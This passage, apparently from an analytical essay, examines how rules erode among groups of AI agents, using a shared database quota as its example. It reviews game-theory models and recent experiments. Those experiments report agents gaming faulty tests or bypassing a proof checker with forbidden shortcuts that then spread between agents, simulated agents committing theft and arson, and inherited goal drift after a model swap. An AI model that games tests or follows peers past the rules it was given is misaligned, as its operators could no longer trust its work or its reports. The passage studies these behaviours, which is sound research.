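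Carelessness can spread in a similar way among agents that all still hold the same norm. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025) models a population whose members all judge others by the same rule, but some make more mistakes than others. The careful members do better than the careless ones only below a certain error rate. Above that rate, the norm can collapse even without a rival norm to replace it.

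### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. Twenty agents each get a chance to defect, which gains the defector 3 points and takes 1 point from every other agent. Each of the others may see the defection, with a probability that varies at random each time. An agent that sees it can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. Every agent has a "boldness", the highest risk of being seen at which it will still defect, and a "vengefulness", its probability of punishing a defection it has seen. After every four rounds, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves, the lowest scorers leave none, and small random mutations follow.

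Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Agents that leave punishment to others do better than those that punish, so vengefulness declines, and boldness then becomes advantageous. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and confirmed his conclusion.

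In a second version of Axelrod's simulation, agents could also punish anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it, a rule he called a metanorm. The norm held in all five of his runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Later runs overturned that conclusion. The norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations in the 1,000 new runs, but it usually collapsed over a million generations.

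In this model, the norm's success weakens it. Before any punishment, a defector is 4 points ahead of each of the 19 other agents, because it gains 3 and they each lose 1. If all 19 punish the defections they see, and each has a chance S of seeing this one, the defector loses an average of 19 × 9 × S = 171S and each punisher loses 2S. The defector therefore stays ahead only if 4 > 169S, which means S must be below about 2.4%. Agents evolve towards this low level of boldness, and almost nobody sees the few remaining defections. An agent that sees one and does nothing is unlikely to be seen either, so it usually avoids punishment under the metanorm and keeps the 2 points it would have lost by punishing. During long stretches with no defections, all agents score the same and vengefulness drifts at random, as the share of retaliators did above. If vengefulness is low when the next defection comes,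 the norm collapses.

This implies, oddly, that raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 should help the norm, because more frequent defections give agents more occasions to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo tested this in simulations, the norm held in almost every run. It collapsed quickly when they reduced the metanorm's costs and punishments to a tenth of their original values, which they considered more realistic, since people rarely scold a colleague for failing to scold someone who came late.

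It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI agents. They change with the payoffs, the mutation rate and the way successful agents multiply. No group of agents will last a million generations, though a generation has no fixed length in the model. The mechanism seems more dependable than the timing. A year without violations is poor evidence that Birch and Cedar would still respond to one.

### The argument for bright lines

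Agents can avoid creeping tolerance by refusing the first step, which is easier if the limit stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on the option that stands out most, now called a focal point. When he asked people where they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. He thought limits in war work similarly. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Enemies who barely talk can hardly settle those questions, but both can recognise a complete ban or a boundary such as a river.

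This favours the written quota of 30 over any higher number that practice might reach. If 31 is acceptable, neither 32 nor 33 is an obvious place to stop.

*Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) gives a more formal argument, based on the agents that have to enforce a limit. Two witnesses to a violation each want to sanction it only if the other does. In one of the paper's examples, a witness gets 4 if both sanction, 0 if it sanctions alone, 2 if it holds back while the other sanctions, and 4 if both hold back. Sanctioning is then worthwhile only if the witness is at least two-thirds sure that the other will sanction too.

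Suppose Birch and Cedar have these payoffs. Each estimates the number of ordinary requests Alder is sending, to within five, and plans to retaliate if its estimate is above 30. If Birch's estimate is barely above 30, Cedar's is about as likely to be below 30 as above it. Retaliating is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 to Birch, and holding back is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so Birch holds back.

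How far above 30 does the estimate have to be? If every error within the range is equally likely, and Birch's estimate is d above the line, the chance that Cedar's is above it too is

1 − (10 − d)²/200,

which reaches two-thirds when d is about 1.8. So Birch retaliates only at 31.8 or more. Cedar reasons the same way, which makes 31.8 the new line, and at 31.8 each of them again has only an even chance that the other will join in. Every repetition adds another 1.8, and after ten of them the line is at about 48. If the payoffs made lone retaliation less costly, so that a witness needed to be less than half sure of the other, the line would move down instead, until they retaliated against everybody. In simulations by Hoffman and colleagues, thresholds kept moving until the witnesses either always or never imposed sanctions.

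A yes-or-no question does not unravel in this way, because no answer falls close to the border. Suppose governments use chemical weapons in 20% of cases, and two witnesses each have a test that is wrong 5% of the time. A witness with a positive result can be 79% sure that the other has one too, which is more than the two-thirds it needs. Similarly, "Alder sent a bundled request" is a better basis for joint retaliation than "Alder sent too much".

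Hoffman and colleagues name several conditions under which a numerical threshold does hold, and AI agents can sometimes meet them. A threshold holds if the witnesses observe the quantity without error. All three agents can read the same request log, so a limit of 30 requests of any kind would avoid this problem. But the actual agreement limits only ordinary requests, and each agent has to estimate how many of Alder's were really urgent, so an exact log doesn't remove the error. A threshold also holds if the witnesses commit in advance to retaliate. People find that hard to do credibly, but Birch's firm could program its agent to retaliate whenever the log shows more than 30, whatever Cedar does. The same reasoning may explain why numerical speed limits survive, since a police officer can issue a fine without waiting for a second officer to agree.

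The usual objection to a bright line is that it may be in the wrong place. Hoffman and colleagues concede that categorical norms are less efficient than a well-chosen threshold. They mention that President Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers thought gas would have been more humane than conventional weapons at Iwo Jima, where a ban on gas may have worked against its purpose. In the quota example, if the line were set at 40 each, everyone could comply in full and there would still be nothing left for urgent work.

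With a clear line, agents also know how much they can take without fear of a complaint. Suppose the three agents had each sent 22 requests a minute, to be safe, when their only duty was a vague one to be considerate. With a line at 30 they can all send 30, and total use rises from 66 to 90 without a violation. A clear line is also easily weakened. If Birch openly exceeds 30 after a port closure, even for a reason the others accept, the line stands out less the next time, and no other number is an obvious replacement.

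Like other precise rules, a bright line gives the firms less flexibility, and that loss is harder to justify if they already trust one another.

### Decline before a known last round

Cooperation can also decline when agents know which round is the last, because that removes the threat of retaliation. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth and last has responded to the schedule, and its view of what the agreement requires may not have changed.

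An experimenter can vary the length of a game to test whether cooperation falls because the end is near or because small departures have added up. If cooperation falls in rounds 8 to 10 of a ten-round game and in rounds 28 to 30 of a thirty-round game, the approaching end is the likely cause. If it starts to fall in round 8 of both, something is building up from the beginning. A game with no known last round removes the end effect.

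In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models for the end effect, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They put five copies of a model in a group, had every pair play ten rounds, and repeated this over many episodes. The prompt stated the number of rounds. People in such experiments tend to cooperate at first and defect towards the end, and with experience they defect earlier. The models didn't follow this pattern cleanly. Some defected at random in early rounds or switched back and forth, so cooperation broke down without a clear turning point.

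Qwen3-8B's written reasoning suggests that its defections had little to do with the end of the match. In round 3 of 30, it calculated that if the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting 4p + 1, so it defected. This calculation is correct for a single round but leaves out the 27 that follow. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total made Qwen more cooperative towards generous partners and delayed its first defection, but it did not help Llama-3.1-8B.

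The same study also tested how strongly models retaliate. In thirty-round matches against programmed opponents, Jung and colleagues measured how much less often a model cooperated after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. The drop was 93 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 47 for a small DeepSeek model, but only 14 for Gemma-3-12B and 9 for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated 28 points more often after a betrayal. A population made up mostly of models like the last three would start out below the 56% threshold, even without drift. All of these models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of what current agents would do.

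*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) studied a public goods game with three agents, run on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large. In each of ten rounds, each agent either paid 10 into a shared pool or kept it. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the three. With a multiplier of 2, a lone contributor loses 3.33, but if all three contribute, each gains 10. The agents knew there would be ten rounds.

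Between 40% and 60% of agents contributed at the start. Contributions then fell, and by the last rounds all three agents in a group usually kept their money. Higher multipliers led to more contributions. Huynh and colleagues describe the fall as a convergence on defection at the end of the game, but every group knew which round was last, so they cannot separate an end effect from a general decline. With Vietnamese prompts, much of the fall came in the early rounds, which is too soon for an ordinary last-round effect and looks more like a reaction to the first free riders. Since about half the agents kept their money from the start, the groups had no established norm of contributing that could have eroded.

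Neither experiment could have shown the step-by-step ratchet of the tolerance model, because the agents had only two options. An agent that must contribute either 10 or nothing cannot contribute 3% less than last time. The ten-round games that Shi and colleagues ran do not show the ratchet either. It remains a plausible mechanism for language-model agents, but these experiments provide no direct evidence of it.

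In a fairly simple direct test, agents with a steady backlog would choose how many requests to send in each period, without knowing when the test would end. They would all see what everyone sent in the previous period, and half the groups would also see the written limit every time. The experimenter could estimate from successive choices how much weight the agents give to the written limit. If the tolerance model's numbers are right, after 24 periods agents that see only recent use would be sending about 61 requests per period, and agents that give the limit a weight of 0.2 would be sending about 35.

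## How violations spread from agent to agent

Suppose Alder's agent openly sends 50 ordinary requests a minute for a week. Birch's and Cedar's agents can see this in the request log, but neither complains, and the database answers every request. The written limit is still 30, but the two agents now know that Alder's agent exceeds it and that nothing happens to an agent that does.

### What others do, what they approve of and what the rule requires

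Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people see others do, from injunctive norms, which are what people think others approve of. These roughly match the empirical and normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition. The written rule is separate from both kinds of norm.

Alder's excess weakens the expectation that others comply, because Birch used to count on two partners to follow the rule and now can count on only one. Cedar's silence weakens the expectation that others mind when someone breaks it. If Birch then sends 50 as well, it is treating Alder's week as a precedent. Nobody wrote down a new reading of the rule this time, whereas Birch's agent did after the port closure.

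A visible violation can either encourage or discourage further violations. In 1990, Robert Cialdini and colleagues reported that people littered more in places already full of litter, but that a single piece of litter in a clean place tended to reduce littering. The single piece may have drawn attention to how clean everyone else had kept the place.

How far a violation spreads can also depend on a single member of the group, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978. Suppose one of ten agents always exceeds the limit, another exceeds it after seeing one violator, another after seeing two, and so on up to nine. All ten will end up exceeding the limit. But if the agent that needed to see one violator needs to see two instead, nobody follows the first agent, and the group has one violator instead of ten.

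### A forbidden shortcut in the team record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest test of such copying among AI agents. Its 17 experiments were preregistered, meaning Vaid fixed the design and analysis in advance. They used 20,111 agents on six commercial models, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct solution could pass every test. The instructions forbade a shortcut that made the faulty test pass, and required agents that could not finish honestly to stop and explain why.

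Only 7% of agents working alone took the shortcut. In teams of 4 or 16, 33% took it in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still empty. According to Vaid, the difference came from one sentence in the teams' prompt, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Agents working alone took the shortcut in 30 of 68 cases when they were given this sentence, while team agents with an empty record took it in 4 of 68 without it.

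In later rounds, agents could read their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted shortcut, 94% took it themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing the shortcut, because agents saw it only if a teammate had already taken it, and some problems may have tempted the whole team more than others.

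Another experiment avoided that difficulty by using a planted record and varying the number of accepted shortcuts in it. The table shows how many agents then took the shortcut.

| Model | None in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted shortcut accounted for most of the spread. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never took the shortcut. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a shortcut had been accepted.

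### Permission or method

An accepted shortcut might spread because agents take the acceptance as permission. It might also spread because the record contains working code that shows agents how to do something they would not have worked out alone. Results for gpt-5.6-luna from three of the experiments allow a rough comparison of these two explanations.

| | No shortcut in view | Teammate's shortcut in view |
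|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about acceptance** | 4 of 68 (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| **Acceptance stated** | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The agents in the lower left cell worked alone while the others had teammates, so the cells are not strictly comparable. Still, permission and knowledge of the method each seem to have a large effect on their own. Agents told only that passing code is accepted often found the shortcut themselves, and agents shown the shortcut often used it even when nobody had accepted it.

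Further results support both explanations. In one condition, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the teammate had been penalised. The share of agents that copied the shortcut fell from 96% to 68%, still a majority. Because the line mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, the drop cannot be attributed to the loss of permission alone. Many agents mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable", though such text may not reflect what caused the choice.

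One experiment supports the method explanation. Showing single agents a piece of code with no author raised their violation rate from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 shortcuts, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these shortcuts in the record took it themselves.

The source of the approval also mattered. When the teammate who had taken the shortcut endorsed it in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 54 of 84 without the endorsement. Acceptance by the automatic tests had a much larger effect. The agents seem to have learned more about what the system would let through than about what their teammates tolerated. This is a problem for the quota, because the database answers Alder's fiftieth request just as it answered the first. An agent could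 easily read that answer as acceptance, even though the database's operator has no part in the agreement and has approved nothing.

### Warnings

A teammate's disapproval had more effect than a teammate's endorsement. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in chat, copying fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In a record of six teammates with one shortcut, 61 of 80 agents took the shortcut when there was no warning, 12 took it after one warning, and 2 took it after two.

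Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the shortcut. After the same warning, 82% of agents took an accepted shortcut and 20% took an unlabelled one. An honest agent's note in the record, where agents read the code, also changed little (78 of 84 copied, compared with 81). If these results carry over to the quota, Cedar should object to Alder's first excess directly and early, rather than leave a remark in the request log a month later.

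Agents that had seen an accepted shortcut were also more likely to take one on new work, at least within one conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them took a shortcut, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% took a shortcut if the first agent had seen one accepted, compared with 32% if it had not.

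### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent took the shortcut in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that took the shortcut rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents were silent. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% in the last round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one neighbour that took the shortcut also took it, compared with 2% of the rest.

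In the first round, 11% of each network's 191 live agents, or about 21, took the shortcut. Only six agents were neighbours of the planted one, so at least 15 must have taken it without seeing a neighbour do so. A separate experiment suggests one reason may be that seeing honest agents fail also encourages violations. When agents could see six honest teammates whose code had failed the tests, 14% took the shortcut, compared with none of those with an empty record.

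Whether violations spread also depended on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though the planted agent again took the shortcut in every round.

Vaid planted the first violation in most of the experiments, so they show more about how violations spread than about how often they start. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single model, and the paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The rule also came from the experimenter, and the agents had promised each other nothing. The results therefore show how a group stops following an operator's rule, which may differ from how it stops following an agreement among its members.

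### One teammate's message

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran a preregistered test of the same question and found smaller effects. They put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three, with all three agents on the same model, and gave each agent a different task with a faulty test. To add pressure, they told agents in the prompt that three earlier attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised them. A scripted fourth teammate then either posted that it had taken the forbidden shortcut and that everyone did so, posted that it had left the test failing and reported it, or stayed silent.

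The table shows the share of agents that took the shortcut.

| Model | Honest teammate | Silent teammate | Teammate who took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0% | 78.3% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.3% | 100% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
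| All models | 55.7% | 62.9% | 66.2% |

Most of the bad example's average effect comes from one model, DeepSeek, whose 20-point rise accounts for 2.9 points of the 3.3-point rise in the seven-model average. The honest example had a larger effect than the bad one, perhaps because most agents that could be led to take the shortcut were already taking it. The honest example may also have shown agents that a teammate could leave the test failing and say so.

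Timing explains part of the difference between models. The scripted teammate posted its message only after every agent had run its tests once, and by then 86% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had taken the shortcut. None of them read the message. The two Claude models usually read it, followed the rule, and told the user about the teammate's conduct in 87% to 97% of their reports. No other model did so in more than 20% of its reports.

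Ozer and colleagues also looked at how agents justified taking the shortcut. Of the agents that took it, 13.7% described it as normal practice after the bad example, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Some called it "the team norm" or "the team's established practice", based on one message from one teammate. The written rule had not changed, but these agents had formed a new belief about what their group did. The coding was only moderately reliable because such claims were rare, but a human coder who did not know which condition each response came from found a similar difference. About six in seven agents that took the shortcut after the bad example gave no such justification, so copying does not seem to require it.

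Half the teams were told that a human auditor would review their chat. With this notice, the share of agents that broke the rules by discussing their tasks there rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the forbidden posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report to.

### Agents that objected

Nobody planted the first violation in a Google DeepMind study by Paglieri and colleagues. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), a newspaper account of the study, describes 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on 71 mathematical problems and shared a library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade them to bypass the program that checked the proofs. Once the program accepted a proof, no other agent could claim that problem.

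The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them found a forbidden shortcut past the checker. Accepted submissions went into the library automatically, so other agents could read how the shortcut worked, and some agents also passed it on in private messages. Within about 27 minutes, agents had used it to claim the other 34 problems.

Kumari reports that 9% of agents exploited the shortcut, another 5% took it up after first following the rules, 24% objected, and 62% never became aware of it. If these groups don't overlap, 38% of agents knew about the shortcut, and most of them objected. Some objectors warned other agents or filed bug reports, and some argued that the offenders should lose their credit and that the problems should be reopened.

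So the rule stopped governing the group's results even though most of the agents that knew about the violations still defended it. Someone who looked only at the last 34 answers would conclude that the whole group had accepted the shortcut. The agents that did change sides reportedly came to treat the automatic checks as the real rules, which resembles the effect of acceptance in Vaid's experiments. The race for problems gave them another motive, since an honest agent could lose a problem while it was still working on the proof.

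The objectors could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody was reading their bug reports in real time. Disapproval alone did not protect the rule. The figures come from one group in one setting, on one model.

### Mixed populations

The longest of these studies, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran for 15 days. It used five simulated towns of ten agents each, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on one model, and the fifth had agents running on different models. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the software let agents commit all three.

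The single-model towns turned out very differently. The Claude town had no violations, and all its agents survived. In the Grok town, agents attacked one another within hours, and all died within about four days. All ten agents in the Gemini town survived, but violations kept rising until the end. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few violations but neglected to keep themselves alive.

Akkil and colleagues found that agents in the mixed town behaved differently than the same models had when every agent ran the same model. They call this "normative drift". They compare violations as a share of all actions.

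| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |

The Grok agents changed the most, and their behavior improved. The researchers suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained them. But violence in the Grok town ran in chains of retaliation, and with only three Grok agents among ten, each would have met fewer partners that hit back. They may have been just as prone to violence but had less occasion to act on it.

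*EMERGENCE WORLD*, published by Emergence AI, which built and ran the platform, draws attention to the Claude agents and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The per-agent results support this only weakly. Two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in the mixed town, and three of those actions were violations, all by an agent called Kade. On the tenth day, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

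Kade's conduct is a poor example of a changed norm, because its only recorded violations were against the agent that had wronged it. In Bicchieri's terms, someone who follows a norm only as long as others do can stop without changing their view of what the norm requires. Kade may have held the same conditional rule in both towns, but nobody in the Claude town tested it. An experimenter could look for a changed norm by checking whether Kade would steal from an agent that had not wronged it, asking a copy of Kade whether theft was now acceptable, or moving Kade back among Claude agents to see whether the change lasted.

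The average rates also hide large differences between agents on the same model. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 recorded violations, while the third Gemini agent committed three. Akkil and colleagues found that the total rose steeply and then levelled off, and they raise the possibility that the population had begun to restrain itself. Emergence AI offers a simpler reason, since the curve flattened when seven of the ten agents died. (The company counts 352 crimes in that town where the paper counts 237.)

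The paper reports one representative run for each town. The researchers ran each configuration several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but in a group of ten, one agent like Flora can change everyone's experience, as Granovetter's example suggests. The company was testing its own platform with cheaper models, and it makes no causal claims about those models. The prompts called physical violence criminal but also described physical dominance as a way to gain influence.

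### How a minority changes a convention

Agents can also abandon a shared practice without violating anything, because a few others consistently do something else. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two letters, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few rounds.

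The researchers started with groups of 24 agents (48 for one model) that had all settled on one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. They counted a convention as overturned when 95% of recent pairs matched again. Overturning it took a committed share of 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Agents on Llama-3.1-70B gave up their weaker letter without any committed agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was 25%.

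A simplified model shows why the threshold can vary so much. Suppose each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and plays the new letter if at least three of them did. Let c be the committed share and x the share of all choices that use the new letter. The chance that an ordinary agent has seen the new letter at least three times is

P(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵,

so the share in the next round is

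c + (1 − c)P(x).

With c at 0.10, the share settles at about 0.11 and the old convention survives. With c at 0.25, the share rises from 0.25 to 0.33, 0.40, 0.49 and 0.61, and the change soon reaches everyone. The change becomes self-sustaining at a committed share of about 17%, but a small difference in how agents weigh mixed evidence changes this threshold a lot.

| Ordinary agents switch after seeing the new letter | Committed share needed |
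|---|---|
| 2 times in 5 | About 3% |
| 3 times in 5 | About 17% |
| 4 times in 5 | About 40% |

Language models seem to weigh such evidence unevenly. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B agents two histories that were identical except that the letters Q and M were swapped. The agents chose M 85% of the time after one history, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the other. They had shown no significant preference in their first round, when they had no history, so an operator who tested only single agents would have missed the bias.

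The threshold also depends on the rival convention. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found a pair of words for which committed agents making up 3% of a DeepSeek population could switch it from one word to the other, while the reverse switch took more than 63%. A convention that resisted one alternative may therefore give way to another. Thresholds in the study also varied with population size.

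These results apply most directly to conventions such as how to count requests. If Cedar's owner has set its agent to always use a rolling count, that agent is a committed minority of one in three, even though nobody at Cedar wants to change the other agents. Birch and Alder lose little by adopting the same method.

The limit of 30 differs from the naming game because an agent that exceeds it gains by making the others worse off. In the naming game, an agent switches to match its partners, and the group does as well as before. If Birch and Cedar follow Alder to 50, the database slows down for all three. The firms therefore can't use the percentages from the naming game to work out how many agents can exceed the quota before the others stop following it. The players in that game also had no written rule to compare their practice with, whereas Birch and Cedar can still look up the limit if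 their software shows it to them.

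## What happens when the agents themselves change

Suppose Alder's firm moves its agent to a cheaper model overnight. The new model inherits the old one's tools and notes, which give the limit as "about 30/min, flexible if urgent" but also list around 45 ordinary requests a minute for last week. The new model has never exchanged a message with Birch or Cedar, and it sends 45 requests a minute. When Birch complains, Alder's firm replies that the agent that made the promise no longer exists.

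### Who is bound, and what carries the commitment

That reply confuses the party bound to deliver the result with whatever stores the commitment over time. The bound party could be the model, the agent or the firm. The commitment might be stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the agent's instructions, its memory, or a record outside the agent.

The model is a poor candidate for the party bound by a promise. Two firms, Alder and Birch, could rent the same model, and Alder's promise would then also bind Birch's agent and the agents of every other customer using that model. A firm could also escape any promise by switching to a different model.

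Treating the agent as the bound party fits the way people usually talk about these systems, but it is hard to say when the old agent ended if a firm replaces the model one month, the notes the next and the tools after that. Copies are a bigger problem. If each agent may send 30 requests a minute, Alder's firm can start three more copies of its agent and use all 120 requests the database can handle without breaking the rule. If the firm is bound instead, the four copies share one limit of 30.

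The firm is the best choice for the quota because it survives all these changes and decides on most of them. This also fits Singh's rule that a debtor who delegates a commitment remains responsible for it. The main objection is that nobody at the firm may have read what its agent promised. A firm can reduce that risk by limiting what its agent may agree to and telling the other parties about the limits.

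| Change at Alder | What Alder's firm still owes | How the carrier can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software summarises the agent's memory | The same limit | The summary loses a clause |
| The firm replaces the model | The same limit | The new model reads the old notes differently |
| The firm rewrites the instructions | The same limit, unless Birch and Cedar agree to new terms | The new instructions leave the limit out |
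| The agent passes work to a copy | One limit for both | Each copy counts only its own requests |

So Alder's firm is in breach the morning after the swap, even though its new model read the notes sensibly. If Birch replaces its model instead, Alder still owes Birch the same restraint, but Birch's new agent may not detect a breach.

### The same notes on a different model

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent behaves as before when its old files are loaded onto a new model, as operators often assume. The researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the same description of the agent as a rule-following office assistant and the same three memories of refusing to cut corners. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a multiple-choice decision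 from one of 12 regulated fields, and then challenged its answer.

Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, but after the challenge Gemma chose a non-compliant option in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. Birch would therefore learn very little by asking Alder's new model whether it intends to keep to the limit.

The differences between models were small. Running the same model a second time changed its compliance by less than one percentage point. Gemma's compliance was 3.3 points higher than GLM's and 2.5 points higher than DeepSeek's, though the second difference is barely distinguishable from chance. GLM and DeepSeek did not differ measurably. Swapping models can therefore strengthen a commitment as well as weaken it.

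The notes raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and made no measurable difference to the other two models. An added paragraph, which said that the infrastructure had changed but the agent's values had not, made no clear difference to any of the three models.

The experiment shows how differently three models act on identical, ready-made notes. No agent built up a history on one model and then moved to another, and in a real swap like that the form of the notes may matter more. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray in which records with fixed fields carried over reliably after an upgrade. With compressed free-text notes, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 points depending on the direction of the swap. A record that lists debtor, creditor, condition and result has fixed fields, while a note like "about 30/min, flexible if urgent" is compressed free text.

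### Inheriting a predecessor's habits

Alder's new model also inherited a week-long history of requests at 45 a minute. Research on single agents suggests that this history could affect the model's behavior as much as the note about the limit.

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the objective its owner gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a single goal, such as maximising profit. The agents then received emails and news articles in favour of a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but no instruction to switch. The researchers compared each agent with one that received no such material. If the agent without this material put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal and the agent with it put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

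The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with a plainly worded profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with an emissions goal. Drift fell substantially when Arike and colleagues told the agent in the prompt that the goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the alternative. They also measured drift through inaction, in which an agent finishes a temporary task but fails to sell the stocks it bought for that task. Birch's agent would drift this way if it raised its request rate for the port closure and never lowered it.

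Those models date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of the same pressure. They also had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its 30-step history in their context. But here Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

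In a related test, the models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had pursued a temporary goal for a long time and failed to switch back. Most invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

Part of this came from unclear prompt wording, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. The takeovers under pressure all started from one GPT-4o-mini run, and a version set in a hospital emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. The goals also came from an owner, so no commitment was owed to another agent. Still, the design closely resembles the overnight swap. A model that would keep to 30 from a clean start might send 45 because its predecessor did. Alder's firm could test for this by giving one copy of the model only the agreement and another copy the agreement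 and last week's log.

The evidence on how often whole groups of agents drift is much weaker. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that nearly half of agents depart from their original purpose within 600 interactions, and that drifting systems complete 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows in which Rath modelled how agents behave, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions rather than observations of deployed agents. This is easy to miss because the paper's limitations section describes the data as coming from financial services applications and mentions observation windows of up to 18 months.

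Rath's categories of drift are more useful than the numbers. In semantic drift, agents lose sight of the task. In coordination drift, they stop working well together, and in behavioral drift, they develop strategies nobody intended.

### When restoring the rule doesn't restore the conduct

Alder's firm could correct the note to give the limit as exactly 30. But if the agent has spent a month under the looser version, its memory may be full of cases it settled that way.

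*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues that an agent has several layers that can change: its original training, later safety training, its self-description, its memory and any further changes to its weights. People can easily read and restore the self-description, but changes to memory are harder to undo, and changes to weights are harder still. The longer an operator waits to reverse a change to the self-description, the more of its effects reach the deeper layers.

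Tallam tested this with gpt-4.1-mini on five workplace decisions. The agent started with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to be brief and decisive, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original instructions while keeping the memories. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the new instructions with the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

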